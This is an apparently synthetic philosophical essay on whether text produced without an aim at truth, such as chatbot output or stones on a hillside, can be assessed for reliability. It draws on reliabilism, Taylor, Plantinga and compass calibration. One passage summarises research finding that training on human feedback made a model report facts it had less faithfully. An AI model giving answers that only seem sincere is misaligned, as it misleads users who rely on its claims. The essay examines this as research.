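# Whether text produced without any aim at truth can be assessed for reliability

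## What reliability is and what it takes to assess it

In the theory of knowledge, reliability is a source's tendency to get things right. People depend on it whenever they take information from a witness, an encyclopedia, a thermometer or a computer program. Readers of a text usually assume that its writer was trying to say what is true, but some text has no such aim behind it. Stones can fall into the shape of letters, a teacher can recite a lesson she does not believe, and on one influential view a language model (the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT) produces its sentences without any concern for truth. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can assess the reliability of such text, and about what readers lose when that aim is missing.

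Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, imagines the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" coming from two sources. A laboratory reports it after running a calibrated test, with logs and standards that would expose an error. A language model working from text alone prints it because numbers like that are common in writing of this type. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, and the same fact about the sample makes it true or false. A reader can ask four different questions about it: whether it is true, whether its source is reliable, whether the reader can find out that the source is reliable, and whether anyone is accountable if it misleads the reader.

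Answering one of these questions often doesn't settle the others. If the sample does contain 3.2 mg, the model's sentence is true, even though a program that fills in likely-looking numbers would be wrong about most samples. A laboratory test that is right 99 times in 100 is a reliable source, but it still gives one false result in every 100. If someone copies a good result onto a slip of paper without the letterhead, the laboratory is as reliable as before, but a stranger who finds the slip cannot tell that the result came from a reliable source. Whether someone answers for a result is also separate from whether its source is reliable, since a careless technician may sign her name under a guess, and an excellent home testing kit may still be in use after the company that made it has closed.

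Some philosophers would question whether a chatbot's text can be true or false at all. On fairly orthodox assumptions about language, words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything, and a program may have none. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences do have meanings and so can be true or false. This dispute matters little for assessing reliability. Even if the text strictly meant nothing, a reader who took it as English would form a belief about the lead, and someone could check that belief.

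### Reliable for which questions

A source's reliability is the share of its outputs that are true, or that work, for a stated kind of question under stated conditions. The idea is most fully developed in reliabilism, a theory of when beliefs are justified. In Alvin Goldman's classic 1979 statement, a belief is justified if the process that caused it produces mostly true beliefs. Perception and good reasoning meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory leaves the required share of truths vague, somewhere well above one half. The share may also cover more than the actual record. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026) describes a tendency to produce true beliefs across relevantly similar situations, which nobody can discover without empirical investigation.

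The notion of reliability also applies to printed text, even though Goldman's theory concerns processes in a believer's head and a printed sentence is not a belief. David Armstrong, an early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. If a reader believes whatever a certain source prints, her habit of belief is exactly as reliable as the source is on the questions she brings to it.

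That last qualification does a lot of work, as an invented example shows. A source answers 1,000 test questions. Of these, 800 are common ones, such as the capitals of large countries, and it gets 792 right. The other 200 are obscure, such as the mayors of small towns in the 1920s, and it gets 108 right. Overall it scores 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. But it is right 99% of the time on the common questions and 54% of the time on the obscure ones, so the headline figure describes neither group. It describes a mixture. If *c* is the share of common questions, the overall score is

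0.99*c* + 0.54(1 − *c*),

which comes to 90% only because the test happened to have *c* = 0.8. A local historian whose questions are nine-tenths obscure would find the same source right 58.5% of the time.

The questions can be divided further. The obscure ones might consist of 100 about places, with 78 right, and 100 about people, with 30 right. A question about a forgotten mayor then belongs to one group with a score of 90%, another with 54% and a third with 30%. Each division also leaves less evidence for each score. With 200 checked answers, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way; with 20 it would be about 22. If a group contains only one question, the source scores either 100% or 0%, and calling it reliable for that group means only that its answer is right.

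Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, in which the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. The problem arises when probabilities are read as frequencies, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, face versions of it too.

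The generality problem for reliabilists is to specify which type of process counts when assessing a belief. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the standard case. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process that produced her belief is an instance of vision, of recognizing trees by leaf shape, and of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since window glass is solid. These types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilism cannot be used to assess her belief until someone specifies which one counts. Conee and Feldman look for a principled rule in common sense, science and conversational context, and call the prospects "worse than bleak".

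Reliabilists have since proposed rules for choosing the class. James Beebe's rule is roughly to use the broadest class that can't be divided into groups with different success rates. This fits the invented test fairly well. Dividing common from obscure questions changes the success rate, so "all questions" is too broad a class. Dividing them by day of the week presumably wouldn't change the rate, so that division is unnecessary. Critics reply that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or makes the class so narrow that being reliable amounts to being true.

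A theory of justification needs a general way to settle which class matters, but someone deciding whether to use a source does not. She can report the figure for each class, 99% for common questions and 54% for obscure ones, and both are correct. She still has to decide which class the next question belongs to, and she may get this wrong, especially when she cannot tell whether it is obscure.

### What a reader needs in order to find out

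A source can be reliable even when nobody can tell that it is. Laurence BonJour illustrated this in 1980 with the imaginary case of Norman, whose clairvoyance is perfectly accurate but who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. The belief is true, yet most people feel that he should not hold it. Norman lacks assessable reliability, which is reliability that the person relying on a source can estimate from the evidence she has. To estimate it, she needs a source she can identify again, some outputs she can check independently, and enough resemblance between the outputs she has checked and the ones she means to rely on.

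A track record has to belong to a source that stays the same. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so a track record that includes the old ones will underrate tomorrow's. The problem is worse with software, because a product can change into a different system and keep its name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers keep revising AI models after release and connect them to databases of recent facts. A score from March may therefore belong to a system that is no longer available in June.

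Independence is easy to lose without noticing. Jonathan Vogel's example is Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She sees that it reads "Full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right again. After a month she has recorded a perfect score for the gauge but has no evidence that it is reliable, because nothing she did could have revealed an error, whereas checking the tank with a dipstick could have. Asking a chatbot whether its last answer was correct can come close to Roxanne's method, and so can looking the answer up on a website that copied it from the chatbot.

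Resemblance is the hardest of the three to secure. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "evaluation gap" to describe how pre-release tests often overstate a system's usefulness in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Millière and Buckner (2026) point to another cause in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A model's training text may have contained the test questions, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how well the model will answer new ones.

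Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether a listener must assess a speaker's reliability before believing what she is told. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the dispute to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume held that we trust witnesses only because we have found that reports usually match the facts. Reid replied that children believe what they hear long before they have any such record, and are right to do so. If Reid is right, a listener may believe what she is told by default, and track records mainly give her reasons to stop. It is a further question whether the same default applies to text that no one offered as true. Jennifer Lackey describes a person who finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by an extraterrestrial. Lackey thinks the finder should not simply believe it, because he has no reason to think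 that the writing really is English or that it is not ironic. Others report the opposite intuition.

### Reliance and trust

Who is responsible for a sentence is a different question from how often its source is right, and philosophers mark the difference by distinguishing reliance from trust. Relying on an output means acting on the expectation that it is right. Trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Annette Baier located the difference in what happens when things go wrong. A person who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed if it breaks, but she has grounds to feel betrayed if a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother.

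Hawley took the extra factor to be commitment. As the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains, she held that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. This also explains why nobody distrusts a table for failing to tell the time, since a table has no commitment to do so. Some theorists reject the distinction between trust and reliance, and hold that trusting people is just judging that the risk of relying on them is low. On their view, a good enough record would be enough for trust. On Baier's and Hawley's accounts, a clock can be relied on but not trusted, however long its record.

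### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed it text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Millière and Buckner write the quantity to be learned as a conditional probability:

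P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

Given "To be or not to", the model should assign a high probability to "be". When its prediction is off, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over an enormous number of examples. To generate text, the model adds a likely token, takes the longer text as its new input, and repeats. Pretraining scores how well the model's predictions match the text, whether the text is an encyclopedia or a novel, so it makes the model more likely to produce true sentences to the extent that people write them.

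A pretrained model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two kinds of score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and coding, it depends on whether the answer passes a check for correctness.

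Researchers dispute whether any of this gives a model an aim at truth. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that models recombine strings of characters statistically, so truth and accuracy are not relevant criteria for their output. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar argument, which they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does, and to ignore later training. They also cite an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can select internal states because they contribute to factually accurate answers. Those states would then have the function of representing the world, though this is less than an intention to tell the truth.

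In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same stage of training, arguing that it rewards answers that seem sincere, whether or not evidence supports them. The result is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports this view. It compared the information a model had received (positive, negative or unknown) with what the model then claimed, using a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association fell from 0.575 before training on human feedback to 0.269 after it. Answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that the drop came more from the model no longer reporting the facts than from confusion about them. This is good evidence against training for immediate user satisfaction, but not against training on checked answers.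 Measuring the drop did not require first settling what, if anything, the model was aiming at.

### Two positions

One position holds that a source without a truthful aim cannot be trusted. Its modest version follows almost directly from Baier's and Hawley's accounts, since a producer that has undertaken nothing cannot betray anyone. The ambitious version holds that readers should not rely on such a source either. The argument is that a producer's aims explain what it produces, so if truth is not among them, its correct outputs are coincidences, and past coincidences give no reason to expect more. Of the three requirements for an estimate, this argument concerns resemblance, which is whether unchecked statements are like checked ones. With an honest and competent witness, we have some reason to think they are, because she was trying to get all of them right.

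The opposing position is that reliability belongs to outputs and how people use them. Thermometers have no aims, but their readings are not coincidental, because heat causes them. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, group beliefs people form from chatbots with beliefs they form by reading instruments, though they note that thermometers, unlike chatbots, can't hold a conversation or take follow-up questions. They think users need to match their trust to how trustworthy the system is, and that opaque training and fluent answers make this difficult.

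So the disagreement is largely about whether something other than an aim connects the text to the facts, and how far that connection extends. Reynolds argues that language models can inherit such a connection from their training text, which comes from people who measured, checked and corrected one another. Some of that correction can survive in the model's output. But a model that works from its training text alone inherits nothing after training ends. If a small town elects a new mayor the following week, the election can't affect the model's answer about who the mayor is, and the answer will be as fluent as before.

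## Stones on a hillside that spell a message

Text that nobody wrote is the simplest case of text without a truthful aim. In *Metaphysics*, Taylor (1974; first edition 1963) describes a passenger who sees, from a stopped train, white stones on a hillside spelling THE BRITISH RAILWAYS WELCOMES YOU TO WALES. She would naturally think that somebody had put them there. Taylor grants that the pattern doesn't prove that anyone did, since the stones could have rolled down the hill one at a time over several centuries and come to rest as letters. Snowflakes look designed too, and physics explains them without a designer.

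But suppose she concludes from the stones alone that she is entering Wales. Taylor argues that she can't also believe they fell into place accidentally. By "accidentally" he means through the ordinary working of natural forces, including lawful and even predictable processes as well as luck. If a storm or an earthquake had thrown the stones into those words, he says, the words would be no evidence of where the train was.

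This is a conditional claim about which beliefs can reasonably be held together. It leaves open whether anyone arranged the stones and whether the train is in Wales. The passenger can keep believing that she is entering Wales and accept that somebody laid out a sign, or she can attribute the stones to a landslide and look for other evidence of where she is. Taylor makes the same point about a stone with scratches that a scholar translates as a record of Kimon's death there, fighting the forces of Xerxes. Anyone whose only reason for believing that Kimon died there is the scratches has to believe that someone carved them to record it.

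Taylor allows that purposeless marks may reveal "certain facts about themselves or their origin", as scratches on a rock can show a geologist that a glacier passed over it. A few pages later he draws the limit slightly differently, saying that stones which fell naturally would be no evidence for "anything not causally connected with themselves". This wording allows more than he seems to have intended, because a national border can be causally connected with stones in more than one way.

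### How far the stones should move the passenger

The likelihood ratio shows how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. Here it is the probability of seeing the stones if the train is at the Welsh border, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is somewhere else. Multiplying the odds she started with by this ratio gives the odds she should end with:

odds after = odds before × P(stones | border) / P(stones | elsewhere).

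Suppose that before looking out, the passenger thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the train is at the border. Her estimate after seeing the stones should depend on how they got there. The numbers below are invented, but they show the difference between cases that Taylor describes with the single word "accidentally".

If railway staff lay out such signs, the chance of finding one might be 0.5 at a border stop and 0.001 anywhere else, where somebody would have to have misread a map. The sign is then 500 times as likely at a border stop as elsewhere. This raises the odds that she is entering Wales from 1:4 to 125:1, so she can be about 99% sure of it.

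If the stones simply rolled down the hill, the chance of their forming those words is tiny, perhaps one in a trillion, but it is the same at every stop. The ratio is therefore 1, and she should stay at 20%. It makes no difference how unlikely the pattern is, because the same probability is on both sides of the division and cancels. Taylor has this case in mind, and he is right about it.

Suppose that white stone is ten times as common on hillsides at the border as elsewhere, so that a scatter of it in any pattern is ten times as likely there. The ratio is 10, the odds become 2.5 to 1, and she can be about 71% sure. She has learned something about her location from stones that nobody arranged. But they would have been equally good evidence if they had spelled nonsense, or YOU ARE STILL IN ENGLAND, because her evidence is the presence of white stone, whatever it spells. Taylor's exception for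 facts about the stones' origin covers this case.

A process that keeps some messages and destroys others is harder for him to accommodate. Imagine that stones occasionally roll into these words at every stop, equally often. Where the words are false, some passengers believe them, get off at the wrong station and cut across the hillside, kicking the stones apart. Where the words are true, people keep to the path. A true message therefore lasts ten times as long as a false one, and a passenger is ten times as likely to see it. Nobody wrote the message or meant to correct it. The ratio is again 10 and the passenger can again be 71% sure, but this time the result depends on what the words say. Stones spelling YOU ARE STILL IN ENGLAND would last ten times as long away from the border, so their ratio would be one tenth, and seeing them should lower her confidence from 20% to about 2%.

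### What the argument requires

The passenger therefore needs her chance of seeing these words, rather than others, to depend on whether what they say is true. That dependence usually comes from the purpose of whoever arranged the stones, but purpose isn't enough by itself. A film crew that wanted a Welsh station and found a cheaper one in Surrey might deliberately lay out the same stones, and they would be worthless as a guide to where the train was. They would be no better a guide if an honest sign-maker had laid them out believing the border was ten miles east of where it is.

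Purpose doesn't seem to be necessary either, if the trampled hillside is a fair example. Taylor could object that the trampling involves minds, since passengers have to read the stones before they can be misled, but none of those passengers has the purpose his argument requires, which is to arrange the stones to convey a message. He could also object that a passenger who knows about the trampling isn't relying on the stones alone. But a passenger who trusts an ordinary sign also relies on knowing that railways put up signs and generally know where Wales is. Letters on a hillside are evidence only to someone who has some idea of how they tend to get there. A physical cause can supply the dependence too, as in a compass, and so can selection by results, as when developers train a language model on answers that pass a check.

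Taylor also overstates the conflict in one of his formulations. He says it would be irrational to treat the stones as evidence while supposing that they *might* have fallen that way. Suppose the sign-makers are at work as before, but at every stop there is also a 0.01 chance that the stones have rolled into the words naturally. The message then has a 0.51 chance of appearing at the border and a 0.011 chance elsewhere. The ratio drops from 500 to about 46, which still leaves the passenger 92% sure that she is entering Wales, while she thinks there is about a 9% chance that the stones fell by accident. These beliefs are consistent. The possibility of an accident weakens the evidence, but the stones would stop being evidence only if she were certain that they had fallen by an accident equally likely at every stop.

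Feser (2022), in *Taylor on cognition, teleology, and God*, considers probabilities irrelevant. He argues that stones arranged by purposeless forces convey no message, so they can't convey one accurately or inaccurately. When a reader objected that a crater on the moon shows that a meteor struck there, Feser replied that we can infer the impact without the crater meaning anything. He is surely right that a crater isn't a sentence, but his reply also shows that evidence doesn't need meaning. A passenger who accepted that the trampled stones meant nothing could still treat them as a geologist treats the crater, as a shape that turns up more often in one sort of place than another. Taylor himself writes throughout about evidence and what we can treat as a reliable guide to the truth.

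### From stones to eyes

Taylor's real subject is the human senses. Besides admiring our eyes as complicated objects, we rely on them to find out about other things, much as the passenger relies on the stones to find out about Wales. Taylor concludes that it would be irrational to believe both that our senses and powers of thought have a wholly purposeless origin and that they reveal truths about anything beyond themselves. This conclusion is conditional too, so someone could accept it and respond by giving up her confidence in her senses. Taylor says that the argument has almost no implications for religion, and he doubts that the word "God" belongs in it.

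Moin, in *Reconsidering Taylor's Design Argument*, collects the published objections and defends Taylor against them. Walter O'Briant objected in 1967 that words and sights are different kinds of sign. Stones that spell WALES are a symbol, which works only because English speakers share a convention, so a purpose must be involved somewhere. If O'Briant sees his office burning in front of him, no convention is involved. His seeing it is an index, a sign naturally connected to what it indicates, and we can't infer a purpose from an index. E. D. Klemke argued in 1969 that we link signs with sign-makers because we have often observed the two together, but nobody has observed a series of eyes and their designers, so he called it "sheer dogmatism" to insist on a designer anyway.

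Moin replies that both critics have mistaken the argument for an analogy. Taylor denied that it was one, and on Moin's account the stones only get the reader used to a way of thinking, so a difference between stones and eyes doesn't affect the argument. This seems right as a reading of Taylor. But most people accept the conditional about the stones because they can see why a rockfall would be uninformative. If the stones don't support the conditional about the senses, it needs some other support, and Moin doesn't really supply any. He sets aside the question of Taylor's justification and answers Klemke by saying that the opposite view is no less dogmatic.

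In 1990, Pieranna Garavaso and Lory Lemke accepted that Taylor's argument is a conditional and attacked the conditional. They argued that natural selection isn't an accident in the relevant sense, because the animals that survived were the ones whose senses were reliable enough to help them defend themselves and find food. They admitted that the details of this history are speculative. But Taylor had said it was irrational to believe both that our senses have a purposeless origin and that they are reliable, so a coherent account of how both could be true would be enough to refute him.

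Their account has the same structure as the trampled hillside, and Taylor had considered something close to it. He wrote that one might as well suppose the sign for Wales arose by accident and survived because it was useful, which is possible but "immensely implausible". It is implausible for stones because they have no offspring, so a slightly informative hillside can't give rise to a thousand others, some of them slightly better. Eyes can improve this way because animals reproduce and their eyes vary. Taylor's other answer was that our grasp of truth goes far beyond anything survival requires. This argument is stronger, at least for subjects like cosmology.

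Moin replies that Garavaso and Lemke have shown only that our faculties are useful, while Taylor was asking about truth. He cites the psychologist Justin Barrett on people's tendency to detect agents where there are none. People who hear leaves rustle behind them tend to think of an animal or a person, but it is usually the wind. Since ignoring a predator is far more dangerous than jumping at nothing, selection can favor a habit that produces mostly false beliefs.

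Another invented example shows how much this helps Taylor. Of 1,000 rustles, 10 come from predators. A nervous animal takes fright at 200 of them, including all 10. Only 5% of its alarms are right, so it is a very unreliable detector of predators. Yet a predator always sets it off and the wind does so only 19% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. An alarm raises the chance of a predator from 1% to 5%, and silence lowers it to zero. If the animal had taken fright at random, its alarms would have been useless as well as mostly false. So Moin is right that an alarm can be useful even when it is usually false. But the habit is useful only because it depends on the facts, and a purposeless origin was supposed to rule out that dependence.

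### Plantinga's argument from evolution

A better-known argument replaces Taylor's claim about consistency with one about probability. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga defines naturalism as the view that neither God nor anything like God exists. He counts our cognitive faculties as reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. He concludes that the probability that they are reliable, given naturalism and evolution, is either low or inscrutable, meaning that we can't estimate it.

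Natural selection acts on behavior, so it can act on beliefs only insofar as they affect what an animal does. Most naturalists think that a belief is a structure of neurons. Plantinga argues that the electrical and chemical properties of the neurons would then move the muscles, and that what the belief is *about* would probably play no part. If so, selection could not sort true beliefs from false ones. Write R for reliable faculties, N for naturalism, E for evolution and C for the everyday view that the content of beliefs does affect behavior, and helps the animal. Then

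P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&C) × P(C | N&E) + P(R | N&E&not-C) × P(not-C | N&E).

Plantinga suggests 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, which is 0.41.

Plantinga had earlier argued that even the 0.9 is generous, using the example of Paul, a prehistoric hominid who has to run away from a tiger. Paul will run if he thinks the tiger is dangerous and wants to live. He will also run if he wants to pet the tiger and thinks running away is the best way to do it, or if he takes its appearance as the starting signal for a race. Plantinga says that any useful action could come from many combinations of desire and false belief.

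Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable and offers his figures only as rough estimates. He adds in a note that they can change a good deal without affecting the result much. But in one of his own variations, which treats C and not-C as equally likely, the result is 0.55, no longer below one half.

Plantinga then argues that a low or inscrutable probability gives the naturalist a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a reason for belief. Suppose you learn that your thermometer came from a factory whose owner hates technology and makes some of his instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely yours is to work, but you would stop trusting it. Or suppose you find something like a radio on a distant planet, and it produces English sentences about matters you know nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. You don't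 know who or what made it, or whether it has a purpose. Plantinga thinks it would be unreasonable to believe those sentences. He argues that a naturalist is in the same position towards her own mind. Since all her beliefs come from her mind, she then has reason to doubt every one of them, including her belief in naturalism and evolution.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that selection works only on variants that actually arise, not on every variant we can imagine. For example, zebras don't use machine guns against lions because no zebra was ever born with one, not because running away works better. Plantinga would have to show that the strange systems of false belief he describes were available to our ancestors, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think he could.

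They also identify a mistake in reasoning about probability. Once we know that a set of beliefs produces adaptive behavior, learning that the beliefs are true doesn't make them any likelier to have evolved. Plantinga takes this to mean that true beliefs are no likelier to evolve than false ones. Fitelson and Sober compare a barometer. If we already know that a storm is coming, the reading adds nothing to our estimate of the chance of rain:

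P(rain | storm, low reading) = P(rain | storm, high reading).

But barometers may still be useful for predicting rain when we don't know about the storm. Similarly, true beliefs may evolve more often because they are more likely to produce adaptive behavior.

They argue that even if the probability were low, the rest of the argument wouldn't follow. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it shouldn't conclude that something was wrong with the pack. A naturalist may have other grounds for thinking her faculties reliable. She also shouldn't assess "the great bulk" of her beliefs at once, because people are good at some subjects and bad at others. Evolution would lead one to expect this, with people forming more accurate beliefs about tigers than about theology. If she had to give up the claim that 90% of her beliefs were true, she might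 still keep the claim that half of them were.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, go further and argue that selection favors true belief, with exceptions. They consider a hominid who believes that a certain mushroom is not poisonous. The belief leads him to eat it whether or not he is right, and Plantinga concludes from cases like this that truth makes no difference to whether a belief is adaptive. But whether the hominid survives depends on whether the mushroom is poisonous, and so on whether his belief is true. Boudry and Vlerick also reject the idea that the same brain state could have had any content whatever, using an example from Stephen Law. If a certain state, together with a strong desire for water, typically sends people five miles south, then it is very probably the belief that there is water five miles to the south.

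Bacteria survive without beliefs, which Plantinga takes as a sign that survival doesn't require true ones. Boudry and Vlerick compare beliefs to wings. Most animals don't need wings, but a bird whose ancestors came to depend on flight needs good ones. Likewise, an animal that acts on its beliefs will do badly if they are wrong. They allow exceptions, such as quick rules of thumb that give up some accuracy for speed, and habits that worked in ancestral environments but fail in modern ones.

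Plantinga has replied to many critics, though not to every point above. Reviewing *Naturalism Defeated?*, a volume of essays on the argument, a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that his replies keep asking how the content of a belief could cause anything if beliefs are arrangements of neurons. The reviewer calls this an "anti-naturalism-of-the-gaps" and thinks that the philosopher Ruth Millikan has already offered an explanation, which neither Plantinga nor his critics in the volume discuss. The question does seem central to the dispute. Fitelson and Sober agree that reliable faculties would be improbable if belief and behavior had no causal connection. If they are connected, the story of Paul is far from enough to show that selection would leave our beliefs unrelated to the facts. Plantinga calculates that a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, each with an even chance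 of being true, has a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁸ of being right about three quarters of them. The arithmetic is correct, but the even chance assumes the point in dispute, that beliefs form without regard to the facts, like stones rolling down a hill.

### Testing one's own faculties and testing a text

Taylor thinks it is hopeless to test our senses for reliability, because we would have to use them to find out how well they had done. Plantinga imagines a naturalist who has her faculties tested at a "cognitive-reliability laboratory" at MIT. She would be relying on those faculties in believing that MIT exists, that she had been there and that its scientists had found her faculties reliable. He quotes Thomas Reid, who compared this to settling whether a man is honest by asking him. Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge by reading it again, could have used a dipstick, but nobody has an independent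 way to check all of their faculties together.

Believing in a designer doesn't help with this. As Fitelson and Sober point out, a theist who trusts her reasoning because God gave it to her has used that reasoning to arrive at her belief in God. Neither she nor the naturalist can answer someone who doubts every observation and every rule of inference at once. People can still check one faculty against another, compare notes and build instruments. Boudry and Vlerick describe science as a slow process of this kind that starts with modest confidence in our unaided senses and gradually justifies more. It can expose particular errors, including ones that come naturally to us, but it never tests everything at the same time.

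The stones on the hillside are much easier to test. The passenger can ask the guard, read the name of the station or look at a map. She uses her eyes for this, but she is testing the stones, not her eyes, and the map could easily show that the stones are wrong. She could also measure the likelihood ratio. Suppose she finds the message at 10 of 20 border stops and at one of 1,000 other stops. Her estimates are 0.5 and 0.001, so the ratio is 500. The second estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single sighting, and the true rate could be several times higher. But she has estimated the ratio without finding out who or what put the stones there. A passenger who passes one hillside once has no such record and has to rely on what she knows about where signs come from.

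The radio on the distant planet is an intermediate case. Plantinga stipulates that its sentences concern only things the finder knows nothing about, and his example depends heavily on this. If the radio also gave the temperature outside the spacecraft, she could compare it with a thermometer. If it reported the weather in Beijing, she could note the report and check it when she got home. She still couldn't check what it said about Caesar's breakfast, and a long run of correct weather reports would be rather weak evidence about that unless she could discover how the radio got its information.

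## A compass that tracks magnetism and shows the way north

A compass needle lines up with the magnetic field around it. It doesn't respond to the geographic North Pole, yet people have used compasses to find north for centuries. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares language models to compasses for this reason, as part of a reply to the charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth. He points out that the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. A program that follows probable wording can therefore track the truth indirectly. How accurately it does so depends on its training text and later training.

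A compass finds north by tracking the magnetic field, so it works only if the needle follows the field and the field runs roughly north. It can fail because the needle sticks on its pivot or because a nearby car engine distorts the field. Similarly, a language model that has only been pretrained is reliable only if its output matches what people write and what people write matches the facts. If most pages about Einstein repeated the story that he failed mathematics at school, a model could predict their wording perfectly and still produce a falsehood. If only one page named the mayor of a small town in 1924, the page could be right and the model might still not have learned the name.

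The link between wording and facts also varies with the subject. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives examples in which a model completes a sentence about the first person to walk on the Moon, adds "little star" to "Twinkle twinkle", and answers "the Shire" to a prompt about Tolkien's hobbits. To a user, these are a historical fact, a line from a nursery rhyme, and a detail that is true only in a novel. The bare model produces likely words in all three cases, and the differences don't appear at that level.

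### Calibrating a compass

A reader who commented on Routledge's article objected that compasses point to the magnetic pole, which is some way from the geographic one, and become erratic in the far north. That is true, and people deal with it by calibration, measuring an instrument's error against something they have better reason to trust and allowing for it.

A hiker on a hilltop has a map that puts a church tower due east of her, at a bearing of 90°. She uses the map as her standard. She takes the tower's bearing five times with her compass and gets 79°, 81°, 80°, 82° and 78°, an average of 80°. The compass reads 10° low, which means that magnetic north here lies 10° east of true north, an angle navigators call the declination. She therefore adds 10° to every later reading. Declination differs from place to place and drifts over the years, so she also has to note that her correction holds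 only in that district, for a few years, and away from iron and power cables. If she travels far or drops the compass, she should check it again.

Without the correction, a walk of 5 kilometers along the needle would take her 10° too far east. She would finish

5,000 m × sin 10° ≈ 870 m

to one side of the line she meant to follow. To go true north she walks on a compass bearing of 350° instead, and the 870 meters disappear.

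Her five readings also differ because her hand shakes and the needle swings. This scatter is random error, while the 10° they share is systematic error. Suppose a typical bearing is still off by 2° after the correction, and she takes a new one every kilometer. Each puts her about 35 meters to the left or right. Since these errors partly cancel, she will typically be about 80 meters off after 5 kilometers, compared with 175 if she had relied on a single bearing. Taking more readings does not reduce the error from an uncorrected declination, which pushes her the same way every time, but she can remove that error completely once she has measured it.

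A stopped clock is right twice a day, but its hands are in the same position whatever the time is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no correction will help. A clock that runs 10 minutes fast is never right and would score 0% on its literal readings, but it is still useful. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, keeps one at home to avoid being late, and when it shows 1:55 he knows that it is about 1:45. Nobody could learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Iizuka concludes that an instrument needs stability, meaning a constant relation between its output and the world, and that its output needn't be true as it stands.

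Text is harder to correct in this way. In March 2023, Heersmink or a colleague asked ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. It answered 1802, while Google gave 1503. Subtracting those 299 years from the chatbot's next date would be absurd, and if the error is a wrong name, there is nothing to subtract. For most factual questions, a reader can use a record of past errors to judge how far to discount an answer, but not to work out what to believe instead. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a source that gets 90% of them wrong is as informative as one that gets 90% right, provided the reader knows to reverse its answers.

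### Instruments, testimony and the person who reads them

An instrument-based belief is one that someone forms by relying on what Sanford Goldberg calls an instrument's "read-out". Ernest Sosa holds that such a belief is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. She might have repeatedly seen it give good results, or other people might have told her that it works. Sosa thinks we need no such basis for trusting our eyes, because evolution has given us a default entitlement to use them. He also treats language as an instrument that we use to learn what other people think, so on his view learning from testimony already involves relying on instruments.

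Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, complains that Sosa doesn't explain how the user acquires her indications that the instrument is reliable. Repeated use alone doesn't provide them, as Roxanne showed by reading her fuel gauge every day for a month. Calibration does better, because the hiker's bearing for the church tower comes from the map and could have exposed an error in the compass. In an earlier paper with Boaz Miller, Freiman also argued that no instrument is reliable because none is perfectly accurate, not even an atomic clock. Iizuka answers that people who see a clock showing 1:55:06 believe only that it is about 1:55, and the clock is accurate enough for that.

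Goldberg sharply distinguishes speakers from instruments, holding that only agents are open to "full-blooded normative assessment". A thermometer can be wrong, but it can't be careless with the truth as a witness can. Most philosophers of testimony make similar assumptions, requiring a testifier to intend to tell someone something, to take responsibility for its truth, and to be the kind of thing that can be trusted. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly classes automated train announcements as fake testimony.

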